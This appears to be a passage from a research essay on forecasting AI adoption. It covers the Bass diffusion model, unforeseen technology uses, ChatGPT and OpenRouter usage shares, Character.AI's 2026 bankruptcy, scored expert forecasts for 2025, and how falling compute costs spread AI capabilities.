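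The thousands of lesser-known models on Hugging Face share some of these features, because nobody can try more than a few of them. Wu and colleagues' classifier usually ranked popular models above unpopular ones, but its success rate fell by 12 to 17 percentage points on average when they trained it on one group of models and tested it on another. The Music Lab researchers had a similar problem when they used one audience's hits to predict another's.

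The market for AI coding models is much less like Music Lab. Buyers can measure quality and switch in minutes, so a forecaster who knows how good each available model is can roughly predict which will do well over the next few weeks. To forecast a year ahead, they have to predict who will build the best model, which depends much more on research than on social influence.

Finished coding agents fall in between. Their users can check the results but first have to know that a product exists. Most developers had not heard of Codex in January 2026, and JetBrains' figures can't show how much of its growth by the summer came from a better product and how much from more people hearing about it.

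## Uses that nobody listed in advance

Unlike a forecaster in the Music Lab experiment, who would have had a list of 48 songs to choose from, someone forecasting the uses of a new technology has no such list and may leave out the use that later matters most. That error could occur even if people never copied one another and chance played no part in their choices.

### Inventions whose uses came later

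The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that big new uncertainties begin once an invention works, because it is often unclear what the invention can be used for.

The laser is one example. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on it, recalled that the patent department at Bell, the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the invention because light waves had never been important to communications. Lasers later transformed the telephone network by sending calls through optical fibre. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, which opened in 1988, could carry 40,000. To foresee this use, the patent department would also have had to foresee progress in optical fibre, because a laser was of little use to a telephone company without it and the fibre of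 the early 1960s was too primitive for the job.

Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, misjudged what people would want from it. He expected to sell it to steamship companies, navies and newspapers that needed to send private messages where wires could not go, and did not think of broadcasting to the public. When others proposed broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon. David Sarnoff, an immigrant without Marconi's technical knowledge, pictured news and music in every home.

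Rosenberg describes his evidence as anecdotal, and he deliberately picked many of the century's most important innovations. His cases show that well-placed experts can fail to foresee an enormous use, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Why general-purpose technologies are harder

A *general-purpose technology* is one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The steam engine, for example, first pumped water out of flooded mines, and it powered factories, ships and railways only after a long series of improvements. AI is a strong candidate to be another general-purpose technology.

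A technology's uses often come from combining it with something else, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten technologies can form 45 pairs, while 20 can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most would be worthless, but nobody can check them all beforehand, and some of the components don't exist yet.

The knowledge needed to spot a good combination is also spread among different people. An engineer who understands a technology thoroughly may know nothing about the problems of a hospital or a law firm, and the people who know those problems from working there don't know what the technology can do. The economist Timothy Bresnahan, who studies why some inventions get reused, focuses on what the original inventor could have known at the time.

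In a 1976 study of 111 innovations in scientific instruments, Eric von Hippel found that users, rather than manufacturers, had invented and first tested about 80% of those that users considered significant improvements. Those users needed a workshop and a good deal of skill, but a chatbot's user only has to type a request, so many more people can try new uses. The chatbot's maker may learn of these uses only afterwards.

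### Probabilities for outcomes nobody has described

A probability forecast divides 100% among a set of outcomes. Suppose that in 2019 a forecaster gave writing help a 50% chance of becoming the main use of language models, translation 30% and search 20%. The forecaster never considered companionship, so it gets 0%, the same as a use judged impossible. Rosenberg suggests calling this "ignorance" rather than uncertainty, because people facing it lack even a slightly informative probability distribution.

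The obvious remedy is to add an outcome called "something else". Its probability can sometimes be estimated from data, by a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n observations include N₁ kinds that appear exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n.

If 1,000 conversations with a chatbot include 40 kinds of use that occur only once, about 4% of further conversations should involve a kind of use not yet seen. But this estimate requires a sample of actual use, which a forecaster doesn't have before launch. It also doesn't show what the new uses are or whether any of them will grow. A planner who gives "something else" a 10% chance still can't estimate the harm it might do.

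A good reply is that forecasters can use broad categories. They could predict that people would put chatbots to some emotional use without imagining a particular app. That prediction describes an outcome, so forecasters can give it a probability and anyone can later check whether it came true.

A forecast that names only a broad category can be right without being informative. "Some emotional use" would be correct whether 10,000 people confided in chatbots or 100 million did. The forecast becomes useful when it includes a quantity, such as the share of adults who will use AI for companionship, which expert panels now try to predict. Forecasters at that stage have already identified the use and are estimating its size.

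### What people expected of language models

OpenAI's publications from before ChatGPT give some idea of the uses well-informed people had in mind. When the company announced its GPT-2 model in February 2019, it listed writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition as beneficial uses. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed completing code and prose, correcting grammar, writing stories for games, improving search results and answering questions. The paper's examples of misuse included disinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays.

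These expectations can be compared with *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues that classified messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* also gives the shares for the three largest categories.

| Use of ChatGPT | Share of messages | In OpenAI's lists of 2019–20? |
|---|---|---|
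| Practical guidance, including tutoring | 29% | Only as "answering questions" |
| Seeking information | 24% | Yes |
| Writing | 24% | Yes |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | Yes |
| Self-expression, including relationships and role-play | 2.4% | Partly, as dialogue and game stories |

The lists look good, given that they were never meant as complete forecasts. Their largest gap is practical guidance. Tutoring alone makes up about 10% of ChatGPT messages, and the lists cover it only under "answering questions", a category broad enough to include almost anything. The lists also didn't estimate how common each use would be, so a reader in 2020 could not have learned from them that people would use ChatGPT far more for everyday advice than for programming.

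The share of messages devoted to each use also kept changing once it could be measured. Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages to 24% within a year, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of work-related messages also fell, mainly because existing users changed their habits rather than because new users behaved differently. Even someone with complete records of ChatGPT's use in mid-2024 could easily have misjudged how people would use it a year later.

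Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues studied traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that role-play accounted for about half of the tokens that open-weight models processed. In the ChatGPT study, by contrast, games and role-play together made up 0.4% of messages. Programming on OpenRouter grew during 2025 from roughly a tenth of all tokens to about half.

Part of the difference comes from who the users are. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, some of whom build role-play apps. Open-weight models also often have fewer content restrictions. The ChatGPT study left out programming done through OpenAI's API.

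A use's share of chatbot activity also depends on whether it is measured in messages or tokens. A chatbot's software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model before each reply. If all exchanges are equally long, a conversation of 100 exchanges makes the model process 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 exchanges' worth of text, about 50 times as much as 100 separate questions would. Long role-play sessions therefore make up a much larger share of tokens than of messages.

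People can misjudge how common a use is even while it is happening. In 2025 a *Harvard Business Review* article named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The ranking relied on posts in online forums, where people are probably more likely to describe an emotional conversation with a chatbot than a request to shorten an email.

### Companion chatbots and Character.AI

Companion chatbots are older than ChatGPT. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, and its developers later reported that it had communicated with more than 660 million users. The American app Replika opened to the public in 2017.

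Character.AI became the best-known company in the field. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to start it, according to the company history *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (Liu [刘], 2026). Its users could talk to characters such as Harry Potter or create their own, choosing each one's personality and way of speaking. One character, Raiden Shogun from the video game *Genshin Impact*, received hundreds of millions of messages. The company did not need to foresee that demand, because its users could create whatever characters they wanted.

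By March 2023, users had sent more than 2 billion messages to Character.AI's chatbots, half of them in the previous month. Investors put $150 million into the company in March at a valuation of $1 billion. In August 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders, so for a while the investors' valuation looked low.

Then the number of users fell. The company once reported more than 20 million a month, who averaged 75 minutes a day on the platform. In October 2026 its chief executive told a bankruptcy court that it had about 12 million, who averaged 120 minutes, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. If those averages applied to every monthly user, total time would have fallen only slightly, from 1.5 billion minutes a day to 1.44 billion. Rijo cautions that the newer figures may date from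 before or after the company cut off open-ended chats for under-18s, which it began doing in October 2025. A Florida mother had sued the company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its characters.

High use did not make Character.AI profitable. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That averages $7 million a month, more than its August revenue of $5.3 million. Its total losses were $8–9 million a month. Since each conversation uses computing power, more users could have made the losses worse. A forecaster could therefore have predicted how much people would use Character.AI and still been wrong about whether it would survive.

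Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). The company partly blamed its legal costs but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), and Disney agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. If the court approves the sale, the app will continue under its new owner.

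Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps in APAC 2026 Report* (2026) estimates that companion apps earned $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. According to Digital Today, that was about 30% more than in the previous quarter, the fastest growth of any type of generative AI app. The app with the fastest-growing revenue was Zeta, which a South Korean company launched only in April 2024.

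Character.AI earned only a small share of this revenue by then. Its subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026, which is about $8.4 million over three months at that rate. Even if every subscriber had paid through an app store, that would be about 6% of what the category earned in the first quarter. The most famous companion company could therefore fail without greatly reducing the category's revenue. But these figures all predate the bankruptcy, and it's unclear from them whether investors or regulators will treat the other apps differently because of it.

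No clear successor has emerged. Sensor Tower describes the market as fragmented, with revenue spread over many new companies. An earlier analysis by the data firm Appfigures, summarised in BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), found that the top 10% of companion apps took 89% of the revenue. Both can be true if there are hundreds of apps, because the top tenth would then contain dozens.

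Companion products have launched and closed quickly in China too. The game company miHoYo ended the online service of its companion *Olivia Lin* 29 days after launch, although at one point 82% of its reviews were positive. DoNews' *赛道顶流陨落，国内玩家“折戟”，AI陪伴何去何从？* (2026) lists two more products that closed in July, while companies including Tencent were preparing new ones. A forecast in 2023 that companion apps would grow and that Character.AI would lead them would have been right only about the growth, although the prediction about Character.AI must have seemed more concrete and better supported.

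### Imagining a use and judging its size

People had imagined AI companions long before these apps existed. In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary, who knew how it worked, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The 2013 film *Her* is about a man who falls in love with an AI system. In 2021, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind warned that people might treat conversational language models as human and rely on them too much. Coding was also expected. It was on OpenAI's list in 2020, and GitHub released a preview of Copilot the following year.

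But examples like these are easy to find in hindsight. Films have shown many uses of AI that never became popular, and nobody counts those as failed forecasts. If people had listed 200 possible uses and five became popular, the list would have contained every success, but a use picked from it at random would have had only a 2.5% chance of succeeding.

People mostly misjudged how common different uses would be. In March 2022, after selling access to GPT-3 for more than a year, OpenAI admitted that it had expected to worry mainly about disinformation campaigns but found people misusing the model for many other purposes. It had not anticipated some of these misuses, and others that it had anticipated were more common than it expected.

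This description fits some of Rosenberg's historical cases better than his word "ignorance" does. Both American and Japanese developers of the video recorder knew that households might buy one. The Japanese companies were more confident that they could make it cheap and good enough, and they went on to dominate the market. The belief in the 1940s that the world needed only a few computers was reasonable for a machine that had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a large room, but people underestimated how much computers would improve. In 2019 the prospects for AI companions likewise depended on how soon language models could hold a long conversation at a low price.

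XiaoIce had reached hundreds of millions of people before GPT-3 existed, and a forecaster who took it seriously would have expected a large market for AI companions elsewhere. But tastes can differ a lot between audiences, as they did between the teenagers and the older participants in the Music Lab experiments, so a forecaster could also reasonably have doubted that a success in China would carry over to America.

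Companionship, coding, writing and search were all familiar ideas for AI before 2022, so it is too strong to say that the broad categories of important uses come as a surprise. The claim holds up better for particular products, such as a platform where millions of people spend two hours a day talking to characters that other users have written.

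## Forecasts of total adoption and their record

Revenue from companion apps kept rising while Character.AI, the best known of them, lost users. Total spending on AI companions was easier to predict than how individual companies would do. Total adoption of AI could likewise be easier to predict than which applications will spread.

In a Pólya urn, nobody can predict whether red or blue will dominate, but the urn is certain to hold 102 balls after 100 draws. If each draw represents a new customer, self-reinforcing popularity makes the split between products unpredictable without affecting the total. Similarly, the leading coding tool changed in 2026, but overall use of these tools stayed at about 90% of developers.

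Totals also tend to change slowly, because they add up the habits of millions of people. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The share rose steadily to 39.2% by the second quarter of 2026. A forecast of no change would have been 11 percentage points too low after almost two years. The same forecast for Codex's share of developers would have been too low by a factor of five within about half a year.

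Total adoption is less certain than the number of balls in an urn, because it depends on how many customers arrive. A recession, a new law or a much better model could affect every product at once, and adding the products together would not average out such shocks. A forecaster therefore needs a way to estimate how fast new users will arrive and when they will stop arriving.

### The Bass model

The standard account is a model that the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969. Let N be the number of people who have adopted a product, and m the number who eventually will. Then

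dN/dt = (pm + qN)(1 − N/m).

The left side is the rate of adoption, for example in new users per year. On the right, pm is the rate at which people would adopt on their own initiative, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, if nobody had the product yet. The term qN adds people who adopt because others have, so q measures the strength of social influence. The last factor, 1 − N/m, is the share of eventual adopters who have not adopted yet. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as users attract more users, and slows down again as fewer people are left to adopt. The total number of adopters over time follows an S-shaped *diffusion curve*.

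Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* that researchers have mostly used the model to explain past adoption. Early data are not enough to determine the model's parameters, and the ceiling, m, is the hardest to determine.

Suppose two products both have q = 0.4 per year and pm = 0.006, so 0.6% of the population would adopt each year without social influence. One will eventually reach 20% of the population and the other 60%. The equation gives these shares of the population.

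| Years after launch | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 35.5% |
| 15 | 19.6% | 55.2% |

The products reach 2% within a month of each other. At that point pm + qN is 0.014 for both. The ceilings affect only the last factor, which is 0.90 for one product and 0.97 for the other, so adoption is growing by 1.26 percentage points a year for the first and 1.35 for the second. A survey of 10,000 people could not reliably detect that difference, because the standard error on the 2% figure alone would be 0.14 points.

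The forecaster doesn't know q either. If the product with the higher ceiling had a q of 0.35 instead of 0.4, the two would be growing equally fast at 2%. A product with slightly weaker social influence can therefore have a ceiling three times as high and still grow no faster at that point. The difference becomes clear only when growth stops accelerating, after six years for one product and nine for the other. By then, nearly half of the eventual adopters already have the product.

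The model also has no term for people who stop using a product, so it can't describe an AI app that millions try once and abandon. It treats m, the number of potential users, as fixed, although that number should grow as AI models become able to do more kinds of work.

The upper limit is easier to know for AI use as a whole. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reports that 54.6% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, 10 points more than a year earlier. That share cannot double, because it cannot exceed 100%. But this reasoning helps little in forecasting hours of use or spending, which could both still grow many times over.

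### Forecasting from a product's attributes

A product has no adoption curve to fit before launch, so Vartanova and colleagues tried to predict how many people own a technology from what it is like to use. In 2022 they surveyed 678 American adults about 65 consumer technologies, ranging from smart TVs, which 69% had at home, to window-cleaning robots, which nobody had. Respondents rated the technologies they had heard of on several attributes. The main model used four: usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use, and social influence, meaning whether people use the product because others recommend or expect it. The researchers asked a similar group about ownership in January 2025.

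They also had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate the same technologies. For each set of ratings, they predicted ownership of each of the 65 technologies using a statistical model fitted to the other 64. These were the average errors.

| Information used | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other technologies | 15.1 |
| Years since launch | 14.4 |
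| Years since launch, plus ratings by people | 12.0 |
| Years since launch, plus ratings by GPT-5.5 | 7.5 |
| Years since launch, plus ratings by Opus 4.7 | 7.1 |

Ease of use had the most weight with all three sets of ratings. With Opus's ratings, making a technology one standard deviation easier to use, with everything else unchanged, doubles the odds that someone owns it, which would raise ownership from 20% to about 34%. But technologies that score well on ease of use tend to score well on social influence too, so Vartanova and colleagues warn against treating the weights as separate effects.

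An average error of 7 points is small compared with the full range of ownership, 0% to 69%, but large for a typical product, since half of the technologies had ownership of 8.4% or less in 2022. The average error with Opus's ratings was 9.9 points among the 26 technologies that at least 60% of respondents recognised.

Hindsight may also explain some of the language models' advantage over people. The models rated the technologies in 2026, when their training data contained plenty of evidence about which ones had become common. The researchers had not published the ownership figures, so the models could not have looked them up. But a model that has learned that air fryers are common may rate them as easier to use for that reason.

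The social influence ratings look especially doubtful. The two models' ratings on this attribute agreed with each other but barely with the human ratings. Vartanova and colleagues think the models instead rated how widely people use a product, which is very close to what the study was trying to predict.

A test for hindsight compared an older and a newer release of each model (Opus 4 with Opus 4.8, and GPT-5 with GPT-5.5) on 16 products launched in 2024 and early 2025. The newer release's training data might have included how a product fared after the older one's training ended. If that information affected the ratings, the newer release should have rated successes higher and failures lower than the older release did. The results showed no such pattern. Ratings did change between releases, but they also changed for the 65 older technologies, whose outcomes were already known when both releases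 were trained. Among the few new products whose outcomes could have been in only the newer release's training data, ratings for successes and failures shifted in the same direction.

This somewhat eases the concern about the newer products, but Vartanova and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out hindsight in the main result, because even the older releases contained information about how the 65 technologies had turned out. The human raters had a similar advantage. People in 2022 already knew that smart TVs were popular, so even the error of 12.0 points doesn't come from a forecast made before the outcomes were known.

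The ratings did not help predict changes in ownership. Assuming that ownership in 2025 would be the same as in 2022 gave an average error of 3.2 percentage points. Using 2022 ownership and the technology's age reduced the error to about 2.6 points, and adding the ratings did not reduce it further, regardless of who supplied them. Vartanova and colleagues point out that three years is a short time and that ownership of most of the technologies barely changed. Among the exceptions, ownership of air fryers rose from 52.6% to 66.3%, and ownership of wearable health monitors fell from 13.7% to 7.7%.

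Past adoption is also valuable for forecasting. The no-change forecast used only a three-year-old ownership figure, yet it predicted ownership in 2025 with less than half the error of the best set of ratings.

A fairer test will come in 2027. Vartanova and colleagues have published ownership predictions for that year, covering eleven products launched in 2025 and 2026. The highest are for an ultrasonic chef's knife, at 5.6% using Opus's ratings and 7.9% using GPT-5.5's. The predictions are 0.6% and 1.4% for an always-listening AI wristband, and 0.4% and 0.2% for a humanoid robot for developers.

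The prediction for the knife looks high. Only 6.2% of respondents owned a 3D printer in 2022, 13 years after the first consumer models, and the knife would have to become about as common in roughly two years. The prediction may be too high because nearly all of the 65 technologies were categories, such as smart watches of any make, while each of the eleven new entries is one company's product. Oura's smart ring, one of the few single brands among the 65, went from 0.8% to 2.8% in three years.

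If all eleven products stay rare, the predictions will look accurate even if the method can't distinguish successes from failures. The predictions should therefore be compared with a forecast of 1% for every product.

Zhou and colleagues also use the histories of similar products. They tested their method on 86 Intel microprocessors, for which weekly orders averaged about 43,000. For forecasts up to eight weeks ahead, their average error was 14,500 orders, compared with 17,200 for the best rival method and 30,800 for the Bass model.

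They also forecast how many likes language models would receive each day on Hugging Face. Given five days of data, their forecasts for the next five days were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.8 for the Bass model. Removing the histories of similar models raised the error by 13%, while removing basic facts about the new model, such as its maker and size, raised it by 5%. When there was little early data, the histories of comparable products were therefore more useful to a forecaster than the new product's own features.

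The Hugging Face test covered only 24 episodes involving 12 models, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1. Each episode was a period when the model was already on the site's trending list, so the test did not show whether the method could find the few future successes among thousands of obscure releases.

### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Few forecasts about AI are precise enough to score. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, collected some around the end of 2024, when it asked people to predict eleven measures of AI for the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. These were their median forecasts on the seven questions with numerical answers.

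| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
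| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The first five rows cover what AI can do, and most of those forecasts were close. Some forecasters had help because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised FrontierMath's top score from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of participants answered after the announcement, according to figures from Eli Lifland in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Even so, a rise from 24% to 41% was not obvious in advance.

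The revenue question comes closest to measuring total adoption, and the median forecast was about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave *annualised revenue* (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the December total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. Most of the rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold.

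A forecaster can do well overall and still get revenue wrong. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey but predicted revenue of about $17 billion. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole of 2025, which was close to $17 billion, but then realised she had probably just multiplied the figure in the survey by the growth she expected.

Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion, with an 80% chance of at least $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Her estimates imply a 40% chance that the outcome will fall outside this fivefold range. The range may be as narrow as anyone could honestly make it, but a company deciding how many data centres to build would need very different plans for $60 billion and $300 billion.

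The participants made the opposite mistake about public concern. They expected the share of Americans who saw technology as the main problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by roughly half. A forecast of no change would have been at least five times as accurate as the median forecast. The participants probably think about AI far more than most Americans do, which may have led them to overestimate how quickly others would start to worry.

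### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting forecasts from a larger and more varied group since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The panel, known as LEAP, forecasts totals such as the share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI.

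The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The median member of the public expected 10%. According to a prediction market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the panel also forecast 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027.

No official resolution has yet settled the panel's accuracy on these questions, but new survey data allow a rough check. According to The FRED Blog, AI assisted with 4.1% of working hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The trade publication TechInformed reported a St. Louis Fed figure of 5.2% for January and February 2026. If these figures are comparable, the true share for 2025 was probably between 4% and 5%, so the forecast of 4% was about right or slightly low.

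The panel's forecast seems to have come close to the actual level of use because two errors partly cancelled out. The experts started from too low a figure and expected much more growth than occurred. The organisers had shown them a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study whose estimate was later revised to 4.1%. Their forecast of 4% therefore implied that use would double, but by early 2026 use had grown by only about a quarter from the revised figure.

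The same revision makes the forecast for 2030 hard to interpret. An expert who reached 18% by expecting ninefold growth from 2% would have forecast 37% if starting from 4.1%, while one who simply thought 18% was plausible would have had no reason to change it. Murphy and colleagues describe the forecast as about four times the current level, which is correct for the revised figure, but the forecasters were looking at the 2% figure.

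Current trends are consistent with a wide range of outcomes. The share of assisted hours rose by 2.2 points in about a year and a half. By the end of 2030 it would reach about 13% if it keeps adding points at that rate, or about 23% if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The panel's forecast of 18% is halfway between these figures. On either path the share would pass 8% by the end of 2027, so the panel's forecast for that year may be a little low.

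Even the starting level is uncertain. The revised study gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for late 2024, with 4.1% as the midpoint, and the 2026 figure falls inside that range. A survey that repeats the same questions every quarter can still track growth fairly well, because the same bias may affect every figure. But a survey with different questions could produce a different level, so whether a forecast looks right could depend on which survey is used to check it.

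The panel's forecast of companionship has this problem too. The median expert expected the share of American adults who use AI every day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships to rise from 6% at the time of the forecast to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 15% of people in its global survey were already using AI daily for emotional support in 2025. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models.

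Neither figure shows that the panel's forecast has already come true, because the first comes from a global sample and the second includes people who have such conversations only occasionally. But headlines could report 6%, 15% or 27% as the share of people with AI companions, so no one can score a forecast unless its question is exact. LEAP does specify a population and a frequency.

The experts also disagreed a lot. Murphy and colleagues estimate that, across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median doesn't show either, so a policymaker who hears only that experts expect 18% would not learn that the typical expert saw a one-in-four chance of less than half that figure.

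### A forecast that doubled in two months

Anthropic has also forecast how soon use will even out across the United States. Early in 2026, its Economic Index estimated that states would reach equal levels of use in two to five years. Two months later, a new edition raised the estimate to five to nine years.

A small change in the speed of convergence can have a large effect on such an estimate. If the gap between states halves every year, it shrinks to a tenth of its original size in 3.3 years, but if it shrinks by 28% a year, that takes seven years. A few months of data can easily leave that much doubt about the annual rate, especially if students, new products or one large customer affect some states more than others.

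The original and revised ranges overlap only at five years, so the original was probably too narrow to reflect how uncertain the rate was. It is too early to tell which is closer, because the earliest date in either range is in 2028. The gap between states might also stop shrinking, because some have far more computer-based jobs than others, and a projection that assumes steady convergence does not allow for that possibility.

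### Are totals really more predictable than winners?

Once many people use AI, total adoption is usually easier to forecast than which product will win. If 39% of workers already use AI each week, that share can grow at most about 2.6-fold, and it can fall sharply only if millions of people change their habits. A product with 3% of the market can grow thirtyfold or disappear. Some of the difference in difficulty is arithmetic, so a nearly correct forecast of total adoption is weak evidence of skill when the total had little room to change.

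The advantage of forecasting a category's total is much smaller before the category takes off. Nearly all of the technologies that Vartanova and colleagues studied were categories, so nearly all of the predictions were forecasts of totals. Smart glasses and video doorbells both reached American consumers in 2013. Nine years later, 2.6% of respondents owned the glasses and 24.5% owned a doorbell. Across all 65 technologies, knowing how long each had been on sale improved the predictions by less than one point compared with guessing the average. A forecaster in 2019 predicting the total use of AI companions faced this kind of problem, and adding up all the companies would not have solved it.

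A total can also depend mostly on one company. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about $5.5 billion of the $6.4 billion in annualised revenue, or 86%. The other companies were too small for their ups and downs to offset much of OpenAI's, so forecasting total revenue was close to forecasting OpenAI's. This problem is common in heavy-tailed markets. It is less serious for the number of people using AI, because each person counts once however much they spend.

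Forecasts of totals have also been less accurate than the totals' steady growth would suggest. The most important scored forecast of a total, the median revenue forecast for 2025, was too low by a factor of 1.9. The growth in Claude Code's share of developers was one of the market's biggest surprises, yet assuming in January 2026 that the share would stay the same would have given a figure too low by a factor of 2.2 that summer, which is not much worse. The comparison is crude, since one forecast covered a year and the other about six months.

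However, one revenue question in one year is very little evidence. Errors in forecasts of totals may also often go unnoticed. When an app closes, journalists write about the people who expected it to succeed, but hardly anyone would notice if AI assisted with 6% of working hours in a year when experts had predicted 8%.

Forecasts of total adoption can also be harder to score than forecasts about a single product. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right, because many firms are small and employees may use AI without their firm adopting it. The Census Bureau also changed its method late in 2025, so its newer figures may not be comparable with the ones earlier forecasts were based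 on.

LEAP could compare the two kinds of forecast more fairly by asking its experts for both on the same day. The experts could predict the share of developers who will use any coding agent a year later and the share who will use each leading product, and the organisers could score both by the ratio of forecast to outcome. The test would also have to include categories that have barely started, such as home robots, because otherwise forecasts of total adoption would have the advantage of starting from totals that are already large.

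## Whether the spread of capabilities is easier to forecast than the spread of products

*Capability diffusion* is the spread of the ability to do something with AI to more people and organisations, whichever product they would choose and whether or not they use that ability. Forecasts of adoption, by contrast, concern what people actually do with AI. For example, once anyone can download a model that finds security flaws in software, that capability has reached everyone who can afford to run the model, even if hardly anyone does.

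Forecasting the spread of capabilities rather than products removes one source of unpredictability. Social influence affects which tool people pick, but it has little effect on how good a model a given sum of money can buy.

### Falling costs and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities spread. How well a model performs depends largely on how much its developer spends on *compute*, the computing power for training it. This money goes further every year because chips get cheaper for the same speed and better algorithms need fewer operations. A developer who invests i dollars gets performance

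p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time.

When training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model (the *performance effect*). Leaders therefore move ahead while others reach their old position, unless performance is near its ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost no room to improve.

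Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast algorithms are improving. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, C, which they then modelled as

C = k × ln F + b.

Here F is the number of operations in training, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k was about 0.168, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

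At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $16.7 million in a year and about $2.8 million in two. Meanwhile, a leading developer that kept spending $100 million would gain about 0.6 on the ability scale, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The smaller developer would have matched the leader's old model but would still be two years behind.

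The factor of six is very uncertain because Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Their full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50, so the cost after two years could be anywhere from $100 million down to $40,000.

The example also leaves out cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would halve the $2.8 million. But the example also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and assumes that smaller developers know the leaders' methods. Ho and colleagues also excluded models made by *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's output and may be one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

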